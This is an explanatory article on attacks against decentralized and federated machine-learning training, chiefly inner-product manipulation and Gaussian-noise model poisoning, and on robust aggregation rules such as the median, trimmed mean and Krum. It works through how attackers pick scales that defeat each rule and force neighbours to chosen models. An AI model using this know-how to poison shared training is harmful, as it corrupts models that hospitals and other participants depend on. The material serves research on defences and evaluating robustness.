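# Inner-product manipulation and Gaussian-noise attacks on decentralized learning

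## How training without a server works and what a dishonest participant can do

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines without a central server. Each machine, or node, trains its own copy of the model on its own data, sends that copy to a few other nodes, and then replaces it with an average of its own copy and theirs. The data stay on each node, which makes the method attractive to holders of private records, such as hospitals. In federated learning, a better-known related method, the nodes send their results to a server, which averages them.

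The averaging also makes the system vulnerable, because a node cannot easily check how a neighbour arrived at the numbers it sent, and a dishonest participant can send harmful ones. Two such attacks are standard tests in this field. In inner-product manipulation, the attacker sends a negative multiple of the honest participants' average, so that the combined result points away from the direction that would improve the model. In a Gaussian-noise attack, the attacker sends random numbers drawn from a bell curve, either in place of a model or added to one.

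The largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the frontier models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter language model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They kept the copies of each part of the model close to one another by averaging a small fraction of the parameters in the background. Averaging only between neighbours is less developed for language models. In *SPICE* (2026), Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested a version of it on 32 copies of a 134-million-parameter model.

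### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write $x_i^t$ for the parameters that node $i$ holds at the start of round $t$. The standard algorithm, decentralized stochastic gradient descent, has two steps:

$$x_i^{t+1/2} = x_i^t - \eta\, g_i(x_i^t), \qquad x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j} W_{ij}\, x_j^{t+1/2}.$$

The left-hand step is ordinary training. Each node picks a few of its own examples at random, computes the gradient $g_i$ (the direction in which its error grows fastest) and moves its model a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. The nodes then exchange their updated models with their neighbours. The right-hand step is gossip averaging, in which each node takes a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models. The mixing weight $W_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$'s new model that comes from node $j$. It is zero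 if the two nodes have no link, and each node's weights add up to 1.

A common choice for the weight between neighbours $i$ and $j$ is the Metropolis–Hastings weight $W_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(k_i,k_j))$, where $k_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) lists it among the standard choices. Each node gives the remaining weight to its own model. Two neighbours need to know only each other's neighbour counts to compute $W_{ij}$. Because the weights are the same in both directions, the weights on each model also sum to 1 across the network, so averaging doesn't change the network-wide mean.

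A network of three nodes with one-number models illustrates this. Nodes A, B and C stand in a line, with B linked to both of the others. Each node's loss is $\tfrac12(x-a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that best fits its data, which is 0 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C. The average loss across the three nodes is lowest at 6. All three models start at 0, and the learning rate is one half.

In the local step, each node moves halfway to its own best value, which gives A, B and C the values 0, 3 and 6. Each link has weight 1/3 because B has two neighbours, so A and C each put weight 2/3 on their own value and B puts 1/3 on its own. After averaging, A holds (2/3)·0 + (1/3)·3 = 1, B holds (0 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3, and C holds (1/3)·3 + (2/3)·6 = 5. The exchange leaves the mean unchanged at 3.

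Over further rounds the mean climbs to 4.5, then 5.25, and on towards 6. The individual models settle at 3, 6 and 9, where training on A's and C's own data exactly cancels the effect of averaging. With a learning rate of 0.1, they would settle at 5, 6 and 7. Some lasting disagreement among honest nodes is therefore normal when their data differ, and an attacker can use it to disguise manipulated models.

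The theory of these attacks uses five quantities, all of which the example supplies.

| Quantity | Definition | Intuition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight $W_{ij}$ | Share of node $i$'s new model that comes from node $j$ | How strongly $j$ pulls on $i$ | 1/3 on each link |
| Neighbourhood size $k$ | Number of other nodes whose models a node receives in one round | How many outside models enter one average | 1 for A and C, 2 for B |
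| Consensus distance | Average squared distance between honest nodes' models and their mean | How far apart the copies are | 6 before averaging, 2.67 after |
| Heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ | Upper bound on the average squared distance between honest nodes' gradients and their mean | How differently the nodes' data pull | 24 |
| Spectral gap $\gamma$ | Number from 0 to 1; one averaging step shrinks the distance from the mean at least to a fraction $1-\gamma$ of what it was | How fast the copies blend | 1/3 |

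Averaging moved A and C from 3 away from the mean to 2 away. This multiplied their distance by 2/3, so the spectral gap $\gamma$ is 1/3. In general, $1-\gamma$ is the largest absolute value among the weight matrix's eigenvalues, excluding the eigenvalue 1 that corresponds to perfect agreement. Papers define the gap slightly differently. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, square that eigenvalue before subtracting it from 1, which would make the gap here 5/9.

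### Ring, torus and complete graph

Three network shapes recur in the experiments. Sixteen nodes on a grid can illustrate all of them:

```
 1    2    3    4
 5    6    7    8
 9   10   11   12
13   14   15   16
```

In a ring, each node exchanges models with the nodes numbered just before and after it, and node 16 links back to node 1. Node 6, for example, receives models from nodes 5 and 7. In a torus, each node exchanges models with the nodes above, below, left and right of it in a grid whose edges wrap around. Node 6 then receives models from nodes 2, 5, 7 and 10, and node 1 receives them from nodes 2, 4, 5 and 13. In a complete graph, every node exchanges models with all the others.

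| Network of 16 nodes | $k$ | Models sent per round | Spectral gap | Averaging steps to cut the distance from the mean tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 32 | 0.05 | 45 |
| Torus | 4 | 64 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 240 | 1 | 1 |

The ring's figure follows from the formula in *Asynchronous Decentralized Distributed Training of Acoustic Models* (2021), which gives the relevant eigenvalue of an $n$-node ring as $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cos(2\pi/n)$. A similar calculation gives the torus's figure. According to *Moshpit SGD* (2021), the inverse of the spectral gap grows with the square of the number of nodes on a ring and in proportion to that number on a torus, but stays constant on a complete graph.

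Connecting nodes in a ring reduces the number of messages they send. In *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), six nodes send 12 models per round on a ring, 18 on a random graph with three neighbours each, and 30 when every node exchanges with every other. Sparse networks also do better in practice than the gap suggests. Takezawa and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which the shape of the network mattered a good deal when the nodes held different data but little when they held similar data.

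For security, the relevant gap is that of the honest nodes alone. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) computes it by deleting the dishonest nodes and having each honest neighbour move the weight it gave them to its own model. On the 16-node ring, one dishonest node leaves the honest nodes in a line of 15, which lowers the gap from 0.05 to about 0.015. Two dishonest nodes that are not next to each other split the honest nodes into two groups. The gap is then zero, and the groups can learn from each other only through the attackers. On the torus, it takes four dishonest nodes to cut off any honest node. Most of the theory assumes that the honest nodes remain connected.

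### The standard attacker

A Byzantine node is a participant that may behave in any way. He et al. set out the usual worst case for decentralized learning, in which Byzantine nodes know the data, the algorithm and the current models of all honest nodes. They may collude and send arbitrary messages, including a different message to each neighbour in the same round. They cannot directly alter an honest node's state or tamper with messages between two honest nodes.

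Against plain averaging, one such node is enough. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for training with a server: if the aggregate is any fixed weighted sum, a single participant can make it equal any vector it likes. The attacker only has to work out what the others contribute, subtract it and add what it wants. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, carried the trick over to gossip. To force node $i$ to a chosen model $x^*$, the attacker $b$ sends

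$$\frac{x^* - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,x_j^{t+1/2}}{W_{ib}}.$$

Suppose C in the three-node line is dishonest and wants B to hold −10 after the first round. The honest models contribute (0 + 3)/3 = 1 to B's average, so C sends (−10 − 1)/(1/3) = −33. B then computes (0 + 3 − 33)/3 = −10. If C had more neighbours, it could do the same to each of them by sending each a separate message.

The example also shows why the number of attackers is a poor measure of the danger. C is a third of the network, but it has weight 1/3 in B's average and zero in A's. The Byzantine weight $\delta_i$ of an honest node is the sum of the mixing weights it places on Byzantine neighbours, and He and colleagues measure the attackers' influence by the largest such value, $\delta_{\max}$. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) likewise counts the attackers'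 weight around each honest node instead of their total number. On the 16-node torus, one attacker has weight 1/5 in the averages of its four neighbours and zero in those of the other eleven nodes.

A real participant can easily send arbitrary messages because it controls its own machine, though a gatekeeper like Agora's, which verifies a newcomer's software before admitting it, can make this harder. It can just as easily send different messages to different neighbours, because no server relays one version to everyone. Collusion seems plausible wherever anyone may join. In the training run behind *Covenant-72B* (2026), for example, peers could come and go freely, and one person might have operated several.

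It is doubtful that an attacker would know as much as these attacks assume. A Byzantine node receives its neighbours' models every round, which is more than a participant in federated learning normally sees, but it cannot ordinarily see the other nodes' models. On a nine-node torus, a victim averages four honest models (its own and three neighbours'), and a single attacker next to it receives only two of them. The attacker would have to guess the others or have accomplices nearby. Knowing the honest nodes' private data is even less realistic, and Raynal and colleagues do not assume it. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) assume that the attacker knows the whole network map, so that security does not depend on keeping it secret, but they concede that in practice this depends on the implementation.

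Some work on federated learning assumes a weaker attacker. In *FLAegis* (2025), malicious participants may see one another's updates but not the honest ones, and *XFED* (2026) similarly separates full-knowledge attackers from partial-knowledge attackers. Inner-product manipulation needs at least an estimate of the honest average, while pure Gaussian noise needs no knowledge of the other participants, so even the weakest attacker can send it. A defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against weaker ones, which is a good reason to assume the worst case in proofs. Experiments with an all-knowing attacker, however, probably overstate the damage a real one would do.

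Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse for everyone, and both inner-product manipulation and Gaussian noise are untargeted. A backdoor attack aims to make the model wrong on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, while keeping it normal on ordinary inputs. *XFED* considers untargeted attacks the graver threat because they can cripple the model entirely. That is fair as a measure of damage, although people at least notice a drop in accuracy.

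A dishonest participant can poison either its data or the messages it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts its own training examples and then trains honestly on them. The usual example is label flipping, where, with ten classes, images of class 0 are labeled 9, images of class 1 are labeled 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker skips training and makes up the message it sends. Model poisoning is the more general threat because the attacker can directly send any message that poisoned data would have produced. Inner-product manipulation and Gaussian-noise attacks are both forms of model poisoning.

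### Replacing the average

The obvious remedy is to replace the weighted sum in the second step of the round with a robust aggregation rule, a function designed to limit the influence of outlying models. Each node applies the rule to the models it has, including its own. Nearly every experiment includes four such rules alongside the plain mean, and *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) gives compact definitions of all four. Below, $n$ is the number of models a node combines and $f$ is the number of Byzantine models it prepares for.

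Suppose a node has five models, each a single number. Four are honest, with values 1, 4, 5 and 6 and a mean of 4, and the fifth is Byzantine, with value −36. With $f = 1$, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Sum of all models divided by $n$ | −4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value, separately for each parameter | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drop the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and average the rest | 3.33 |
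| Geometric median | The point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to all models | 4 |
| Krum | The one model with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest other models | 5 |

The attacker has exactly reversed the plain mean. The other four results all lie among the honest values, and they would stay the same if the attacker sent minus a million instead. The trimmed mean drops −36 and 6 and averages 1, 4 and 5. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its two nearest values and picks the value with the lowest total. It picks 5, which scores 1 + 1 = 2 from its distances to 4 and 6. The values 4 and 6 each score 5, 1 scores 25 and −36 scores 2,969.

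For single numbers, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, but for longer lists it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, so it may produce a model that no node sent. The geometric median works on whole models and resists outliers because each model pulls on the result with the same force at any distance, whereas a model's pull on the mean grows with distance.

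Krum compares each model only with its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues showed, two colluding attackers can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the model closest to all the others. One attacker sends a model with enormous parameter values, which drags the mean of all the models far from the honest ones. The other places its own model at that mean, so the rule selects it. Counting only the nearest models excludes the enormous one.

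None of these rules fully removes the attacker's influence. In the example, the attacker can still shift the median anywhere between 4 and 5, and the trimmed mean between 3.33 and 5, by choosing a less extreme number. This range widens with the spread of the honest values, so heterogeneity helps the attacker. The rules also discard honest information, as the trimmed mean did with the 6. Malkani tested them on groups of four to six hospitals and found that, without weighting by size, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median discounted whichever hospital's updates lay furthest from the rest, which was sometimes one of the larger hospitals. Other rules clip models that are far from the node's own, or average only the models nearest to it.

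In a small neighbourhood, these rules have few models to combine. Krum needs $n \ge 2f+3$ models, so it takes five to tolerate one attacker. A torus node has exactly five, counting its own and those of its four neighbours. A ring node has only three, so it cannot use Krum, and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ discards two of the three and becomes the median. If both of its neighbours are Byzantine, they hold the majority and can set the median to any value.

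## Inner-product manipulation: reversing the direction of learning

In the last example, every robust rule returned a value among the honest ones, however extreme the attacker's number was. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued in *Fall of Empires* that this is not enough to protect training, because an aggregate can be close to the honest average and still point in a direction that makes the model worse. They used the name inner-product manipulation (IPM) for attacks that exploit this. Some papers call the attack Fall of Empires, or FOE, after the title.

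Xie and colleagues studied training with a server. Each of $m$ workers sends a gradient, the server combines them into one aggregate $A$, and the model moves from $x$ to $x - \eta A$. In decentralized learning, the attacker has to put the reversed average into the model parameters it sends, but the argument about direction is easiest to follow with gradients.

### The descent condition

To take the inner product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The inner product is positive if the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more. For a small learning rate,

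$$F(x - \eta A) \approx F(x) - \eta\,\langle \nabla F(x), A\rangle,$$

where $F$ is the loss and $\nabla F(x)$ is its true gradient. The loss therefore falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Suppose the true gradient is (2, 1). The aggregate (1, −1) has an inner product of 2 − 1 = 1 with it, so a small step lowers the loss even though the second parameter moves the wrong way. The aggregate (−1, 1) has an inner product of −1, so a step along it raises the loss.

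Honest gradients are partly random because each worker computes its own from a small batch of examples. Xie and colleagues therefore define safety by the average outcome. A rule is safe if $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[A]\rangle \ge 0$ whatever the attackers send, where $g$ is the true gradient.

Most earlier guarantees concerned distance instead. They showed that the aggregate stays within some distance $D$ of the true gradient. That gives

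$$\langle g, A\rangle \;\ge\; \|g\|^2 - D\,\|g\| \;=\; \|g\|\,(\|g\| - D),$$

which is positive only while the gradient is longer than $D$. Take $D = 0.5$. If the gradient has length 2, the aggregate still has a component of at least 1.5 in the right direction. If the gradient has length 0.2, the aggregate can have length 0.3 and point exactly the wrong way, without breaking the guarantee.

The gradient shrinks during training and is zero at a minimum of the loss. The noise remains, because one worker's 50 images still give a different gradient from another's 50 even at the best possible model. The distance $D$ depends on that difference, so it does not shrink to zero either. Eventually the gradient becomes shorter than $D$, and a bound on distance no longer constrains direction.

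How much this matters depends on when it happens. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) shows that for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), gradient descent with a bounded aggregation error still converges to a plateau whose height grows with the square of the error. Bounding the error therefore helps, but if the noise is large, the plateau may be too high for the model to be useful.

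The idea of testing the direction predates 2019. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, restate the definition of resilience that Blanchard and colleagues had used for Krum, which already requires a positive inner product between the true gradient and the expected aggregate. The weak point is that Krum's proof assumes the noise stays smaller than a fixed fraction of the gradient's length. Xie and colleagues accept the proof but point out that no run with noisy gradients can satisfy this assumption all the way to a minimum.

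### The attack and its scale

Let $q$ of the $m$ workers be attackers, and let $v_1, \dots, v_{m-q}$ be the honest gradients with average $\bar v$. In IPM every attacker sends the same vector,

$$u = -\frac{\varepsilon}{m-q}\sum_{i=1}^{m-q} v_i = -\varepsilon\,\bar v,$$

where $\varepsilon > 0$ is the attack scale. Against a plain mean, the effect follows from adding up the two groups:

$$\frac{(m-q)\,\bar v - q\,\varepsilon\,\bar v}{m} = \frac{(m-q) - q\,\varepsilon}{m}\;\bar v.$$

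The aggregate is a multiple of the honest average, and the multiple turns negative once $\varepsilon > (m-q)/q$. In the earlier example with honest values 1, 4, 5 and 6, the attacker's −36 was IPM at scale 9. The threshold for one attacker among five is 4, and scale 9 gives a multiple of −1.

| Attackers among 25 workers | Scale above which the plain mean reverses | Multiple of $\bar v$ that the mean returns at $\varepsilon = 1$ |
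|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 0.04 |

A lone attacker among 25 has to send a vector more than 24 times as long as the honest average, which a simple length check would probably catch. With twelve attackers, each vector needs to be only slightly longer than the honest average. That average is shorter than a typical honest gradient because averaging cancels much of the noise, so at scale 1 the malicious vectors may well be the shortest the server receives. A Little Is Enough (ALIE), which experiments often run alongside IPM, instead shifts the honest average by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation.

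### Why large scales break the median

Xie and colleagues analyse the coordinate-wise median when honest workers outnumber attackers by one, so that $m = 2q+1$. The median treats each parameter separately, so one parameter is enough to follow the argument. Suppose its true gradient $g$ is positive.

The $q$ attackers all send a value below the smallest honest value. In sorted order, their $q$ values come before the $q+1$ honest ones, so the median, at position $q+1$, is the smallest honest value. The smallest of several noisy values tends to lie well below their mean. If the noise is large compared with $g$, the median lies below zero, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

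Their toy example has three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five values −0.1. This value comes from an honest worker and is only 0.2 away from the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign.

The example becomes more informative if both attackers follow the IPM formula and send $-0.1\varepsilon$. The median is then −0.01 at scale 0.1, −0.05 at scale 0.5, and −0.1 at scale 1 and everything above it. In general, with $q$ attackers, $q+1$ honest values and a positive honest mean,

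$$\text{median} = \max(v_{\min},\, -\varepsilon \bar v),$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest honest value. If even one honest value is negative, any positive scale reverses the median. Raising the scale strengthens the reversal until the median reaches $v_{\min}$. Beyond that point a larger scale adds nothing, but it costs the attacker nothing either, since the median depends only on the order of the values and not on how far apart they are. A large scale is therefore a safe choice against the median. It also puts the attackers' values beyond all the honest ones for more of the model's parameters.

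The theorem goes further and gives a condition for reversal. If honest gradients have standard deviation at least $\sigma$ in every parameter, it states that the expected smallest honest value is at most

$$g - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m-q-1}}.$$

The median would then reverse direction whenever $|g| < \sigma/\sqrt{m-q-1}$ in every parameter. For 25 workers and 12 attackers, this threshold is about $0.29\sigma$.

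This is not true for all kinds of noise. Suppose each honest gradient is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so the theorem's threshold is about 0.029 and its condition holds comfortably. But with 13 honest values among 25, the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Since no honest value is negative, the median cannot be negative whatever the attackers send.

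The proof wrongly uses the standard deviation of the distribution, but an inequality of this form holds for the standard deviation of the 13 values drawn from it. In this example, 88% of such samples are all zeros and have a standard deviation of zero. The average standard deviation within a sample is about 0.033, a third of $\sigma$. With that number, the inequality shows only that the expected minimum is at most 0.0004, which is compatible with no reversal.

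For bell-shaped noise the theorem's conclusion is right, but its condition is much stricter than necessary. The expected minimum of 13 draws from a normal distribution is about $1.67\sigma$ below the mean, so the median reverses on average whenever $g$ is below $1.67\sigma$, nearly six times the theorem's threshold. A gradient averaged over a batch of examples is usually closer to bell-shaped than to the counterexample. The exceptions are probably parameters that rarely receive any gradient, such as those representing a rare word in a language model. The attack can stall these parameters more easily than reverse them.

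The median is much harder to reverse when there are fewer attackers. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, all sending values below the honest ones, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values. For normal noise, this value lies only $0.31\sigma$ below the mean, so the gradient must be more than five times smaller than with 12 attackers before the median reverses.

### Why small scales break Krum

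Krum scores each vector by its squared distances to its $m-q-2$ nearest neighbours and rejects vectors far from the others, so an attack with a very large scale fails. However, the attackers' vectors are identical, so the distances between them are zero, which lowers their scores.

Xie and colleagues take the largest number of attackers $q$ that Krum permits, so $m = 2q+3$ and each score sums $q+1$ distances. An attacker's vector has $q-1$ exact copies at distance zero, so only two distances, both to honest vectors, add to its score. An honest vector has no copies, so all $q+1$ distances add to its score.

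In their toy example, the six honest gradients are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217. The three attackers all send −0.1, which is IPM at scale 0.46. With nine workers, three of them attackers, each gradient's score uses its four nearest neighbours.

| Value | Squared distances to the four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (each attacker) | 0, 0, 0.0100, 0.0144 | 0.0244 |
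| 0 | 0.0004, 0.0100, 0.0100, 0.0100 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004, 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0144 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0196, 0.0576 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.0576 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.0144, 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.0144, 0.0576, 0.1296, 0.2304 | 0.4320 |

Krum picks −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The honest values are spread out, while the attackers' values are clustered just beyond the edge of the honest group. The plain mean of the nine values is 0.11, which has the right sign, so in this case Krum does worse than no defence.

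Changing the scale while keeping the six honest values shows how differently the rules react.

| Scale $\varepsilon$ | Each attacker sends | Plain mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 10 | −2.17 | −0.58 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Krum picks the attackers' value at scales between about 0.19 and 1.01. Below that range it picks 0, which stalls the parameter. Above it, the attackers' value is too far from the honest values for Krum to pick, and it returns the honest value 0.14. The plain mean reverses direction only above scale 2. The median stays at 0.02 at every scale because there are only three attackers and none of the honest values is negative. But 0.02 is less than a tenth of the honest mean, so learning would be slow.

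The theorem for Krum makes two assumptions about the honest gradients. Each lies no further from the average $\bar v$ than the length of $\bar v$, and any two of them are at least $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ apart. The proof then has three steps:

1. An attacker's vector is at most $(2+\varepsilon)\|\bar v\|$ from any honest gradient, and only two such distances count, so its score is at most $2(2+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar v\|^2$.
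2. An honest gradient is at least $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$ from every other vector, honest or malicious, so its score is at least $(m-q-2)\,\varepsilon^2\|\bar v\|^2$.
3. Krum must pick an attacker if the first number is below the second, which happens when

$$m - q > \frac{2(\varepsilon+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 2.$$

This requires more than 20 honest workers at scale 1, more than 52 at scale 0.5 and more than 884 at scale 0.1. The other assumption caps the scale at roughly 1.5, because gradients that all lie within $\|\bar v\|$ of their average cannot all be far from one another. This cap reconciles the formula, which seems to favour large scales, with the advice Xie and colleagues draw from it to use small ones. The theorem therefore covers only a narrow range of scales unless there are many workers. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Xie and colleagues note, and in their experiment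 Krum failed at scale 1 and below with only 14 honest workers.

A rougher calculation matches what happened more closely. In a model with many parameters, the random errors of different workers are nearly orthogonal, so the honest gradients are all about equally far apart. Let $S$ be their typical distance from $\bar v$. With 14 honest workers, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about $2.15S^2$, and the squared distance from an attacker to an honest gradient is about $S^2 + (1+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar v\|^2$.

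With 11 attackers, Krum adds up 12 distances. An honest gradient whose nearest neighbours are all honest scores about $25.8S^2$, and an attacker scores $2S^2 + 2(1+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar v\|^2$. The attacker has the lower score as long as

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\|\bar v\| < 3.45\,S.$$

If the honest spread $S$ equals the length of the honest average, every scale up to about 2.4 defeats Krum. A scale of 10 works only if $S$ is more than three times that length. Noise therefore widens the range of scales that defeat Krum, and the attacker's advantage grows late in training, as it does with the median.

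### The CIFAR-10 experiment of 2019

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained a small network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Each of 25 workers computed its gradient on batches of 50 images drawn from the same data. The attack began only after the model had made some progress, in one case at the 100th epoch (pass through the data). In each round the attackers replaced 12 randomly chosen gradients when the server used the median, and 11 when it used Krum. They averaged each result over ten runs and compared it with training without an attack.

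The last column below, calculated from the formula for the plain mean, gives the multiple of the honest average that plain averaging would have returned under the same attack.

| Rule | Attackers | Scale $\varepsilon$ | Outcome | Plain mean would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | 10 | Failed | −4.28 |
| Median | 12 | 0.1 | Failed | 0.47 |
| Median | 12 | 0 | Stopped making progress | 0.52 |
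| Median | 12 | −10 | Trained successfully | 5.32 |
| Krum | 11 | 0.1 | Failed | 0.52 |
| Krum | 11 | 0.5 | Failed | 0.34 |
| Krum | 11 | 1 | Failed | 0.12 |
| Krum | 11 | 10 | Trained successfully | −3.84 |

The formula for the median explains the first three rows. At scale 0 the attackers send zeros, and the median is zero for every parameter on which the honest workers disagree about the sign. At scale −10 the attackers send ten times the honest average in the right direction, so the result is weak evidence of security, although Xie and colleagues count it as a successful defence.

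In four of the six failures, plain averaging would have kept between a third and half of the honest gradient, which shows that a robust rule can introduce a weakness that plain averaging does not have. This doesn't make plain averaging the better choice, since an attacker who knew that the server used it would raise the scale.

Earlier experiments missed both weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but scaled it to a large length, which Krum handles well. Earlier tests of the median used flipped labels. Xie and colleagues think that gradients from flipped labels fall on both sides of the honest ones and largely cancel out, whereas an effective attack puts every malicious value on the side opposite to the honest mean.

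The setting favoured the attackers because they were as numerous as each rule can tolerate in theory and knew every honest gradient. But all workers drew from the same data, and the attackers would have had more room among hospitals or phones, whose data differ. The results show that the two rules can fail, but the paper gives no way to estimate how often they would.

### Choosing the scale by search

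An experiment with a fixed scale tests an aggregation rule at only that scale. Krum looks safe at scale 10, and the plain mean looks nearly unharmed at scale 0.1. Two papers can both report results "under IPM" even though their attack scales differ by a factor of 100.

Later papers often write the attack in a slightly different form. Each attacker sends

$$(1-\tau)\,\bar v, \qquad \tau = 1 + \varepsilon.$$

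*Fall of Empires*'s scale of 0.1 corresponds to $\tau = 1.1$ in this notation, the value that *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses. At $\tau = 1$ the attackers send zeros, and at $\tau = 2$ they send the negative of the honest average. Values between 0 and 1 give a scaled-down copy of the honest average, which slows learning with a plain mean but doesn't reverse it.

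The stronger tests of 2026 choose $\tau$ by search. Gaucher and colleagues use a line search to find the value with the greatest impact. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search in every round. The attackers try a range of values and keep the one that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest average. This assumes that they know which rule the server uses and can compute its output before they send anything.

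In the nine-value example, such a search would raise the scale from 0.46 to about 1.01, where Krum still picks the attackers' value. That value is now about −0.22, almost exactly the reverse of the honest mean of 0.217. A slightly larger scale would make Krum switch to the honest value 0.14, so a search with a fine enough grid stops just before the switch. Against the median with a bare honest majority, the search settles on any scale large enough to reach the smallest honest value. Against the plain mean, the distance grows in proportion to $\tau$, so the search always takes the largest value in its range, and the result depends entirely on the range's upper limit.

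*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) still uses a fixed scale, with attackers sending $-z$ times the honest average for a constant $z$. This is reasonable for comparing two algorithms under identical conditions, but a good result at one value of $z$ is weak evidence that a rule withstands IPM in general.

Even the search does not reliably find the most damaging scale. Xiang and colleagues also ran a fixed attack at $\tau = 2$, which they call bit-flipping, in training runs of 800 rounds where each participant held images from only two of the ten classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trimmed mean reached 67.5% accuracy under the fixed attack and 73.6% under the tuned one, and the geometric median reached 77.4% and 86.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the accuracies under the two attacks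 were within three percentage points of each other for all four rules tested.

The search maximises the distance in a single round, but accuracy depends on the combined effect of hundreds of rounds, so a large push in one round may matter less than moderate pushes that keep the same direction across rounds. Xie and colleagues had also criticised the use of distance in robustness proofs. An attacker following their argument closely would instead search for the scale that makes the inner product with the true gradient most negative.

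## Gaussian-noise updates: adding variance without a direction

Inner-product manipulation harms training by pushing the model in the same direction every round. A Gaussian-noise attacker sends new random numbers each round, so its updates have no common direction and can do harm only through their size.

### Replacing the honest vector or adding to it

Let $z$ be a list of $d$ random numbers, one per parameter, each from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual shorthand is $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$. Let $v$ be the gradient or model that the attacker would have sent if it were honest. The attack has two forms:

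$$u = z \quad \text{(replacement)}, \qquad\qquad u = v + z \quad \text{(addition)}.$$

An attacker who uses replacement doesn't have to train at all. With addition, its honest work is still there underneath the noise.

Replacing the update with noise is the older form of the attack. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) lists "Gaussian" attackers among those that Krum withstands. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) replaced 6 of 20 gradients with normal vectors of standard deviation 200. They classed this as a weaker attack, and training still went well even with the medoid, a rule that returns the vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The medoid did fail when the attackers sent an enormous reversed sum of the honest gradients. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness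 in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) used replacement with a standard deviation of 30 in a network without a server. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) used a standard deviation of 1.

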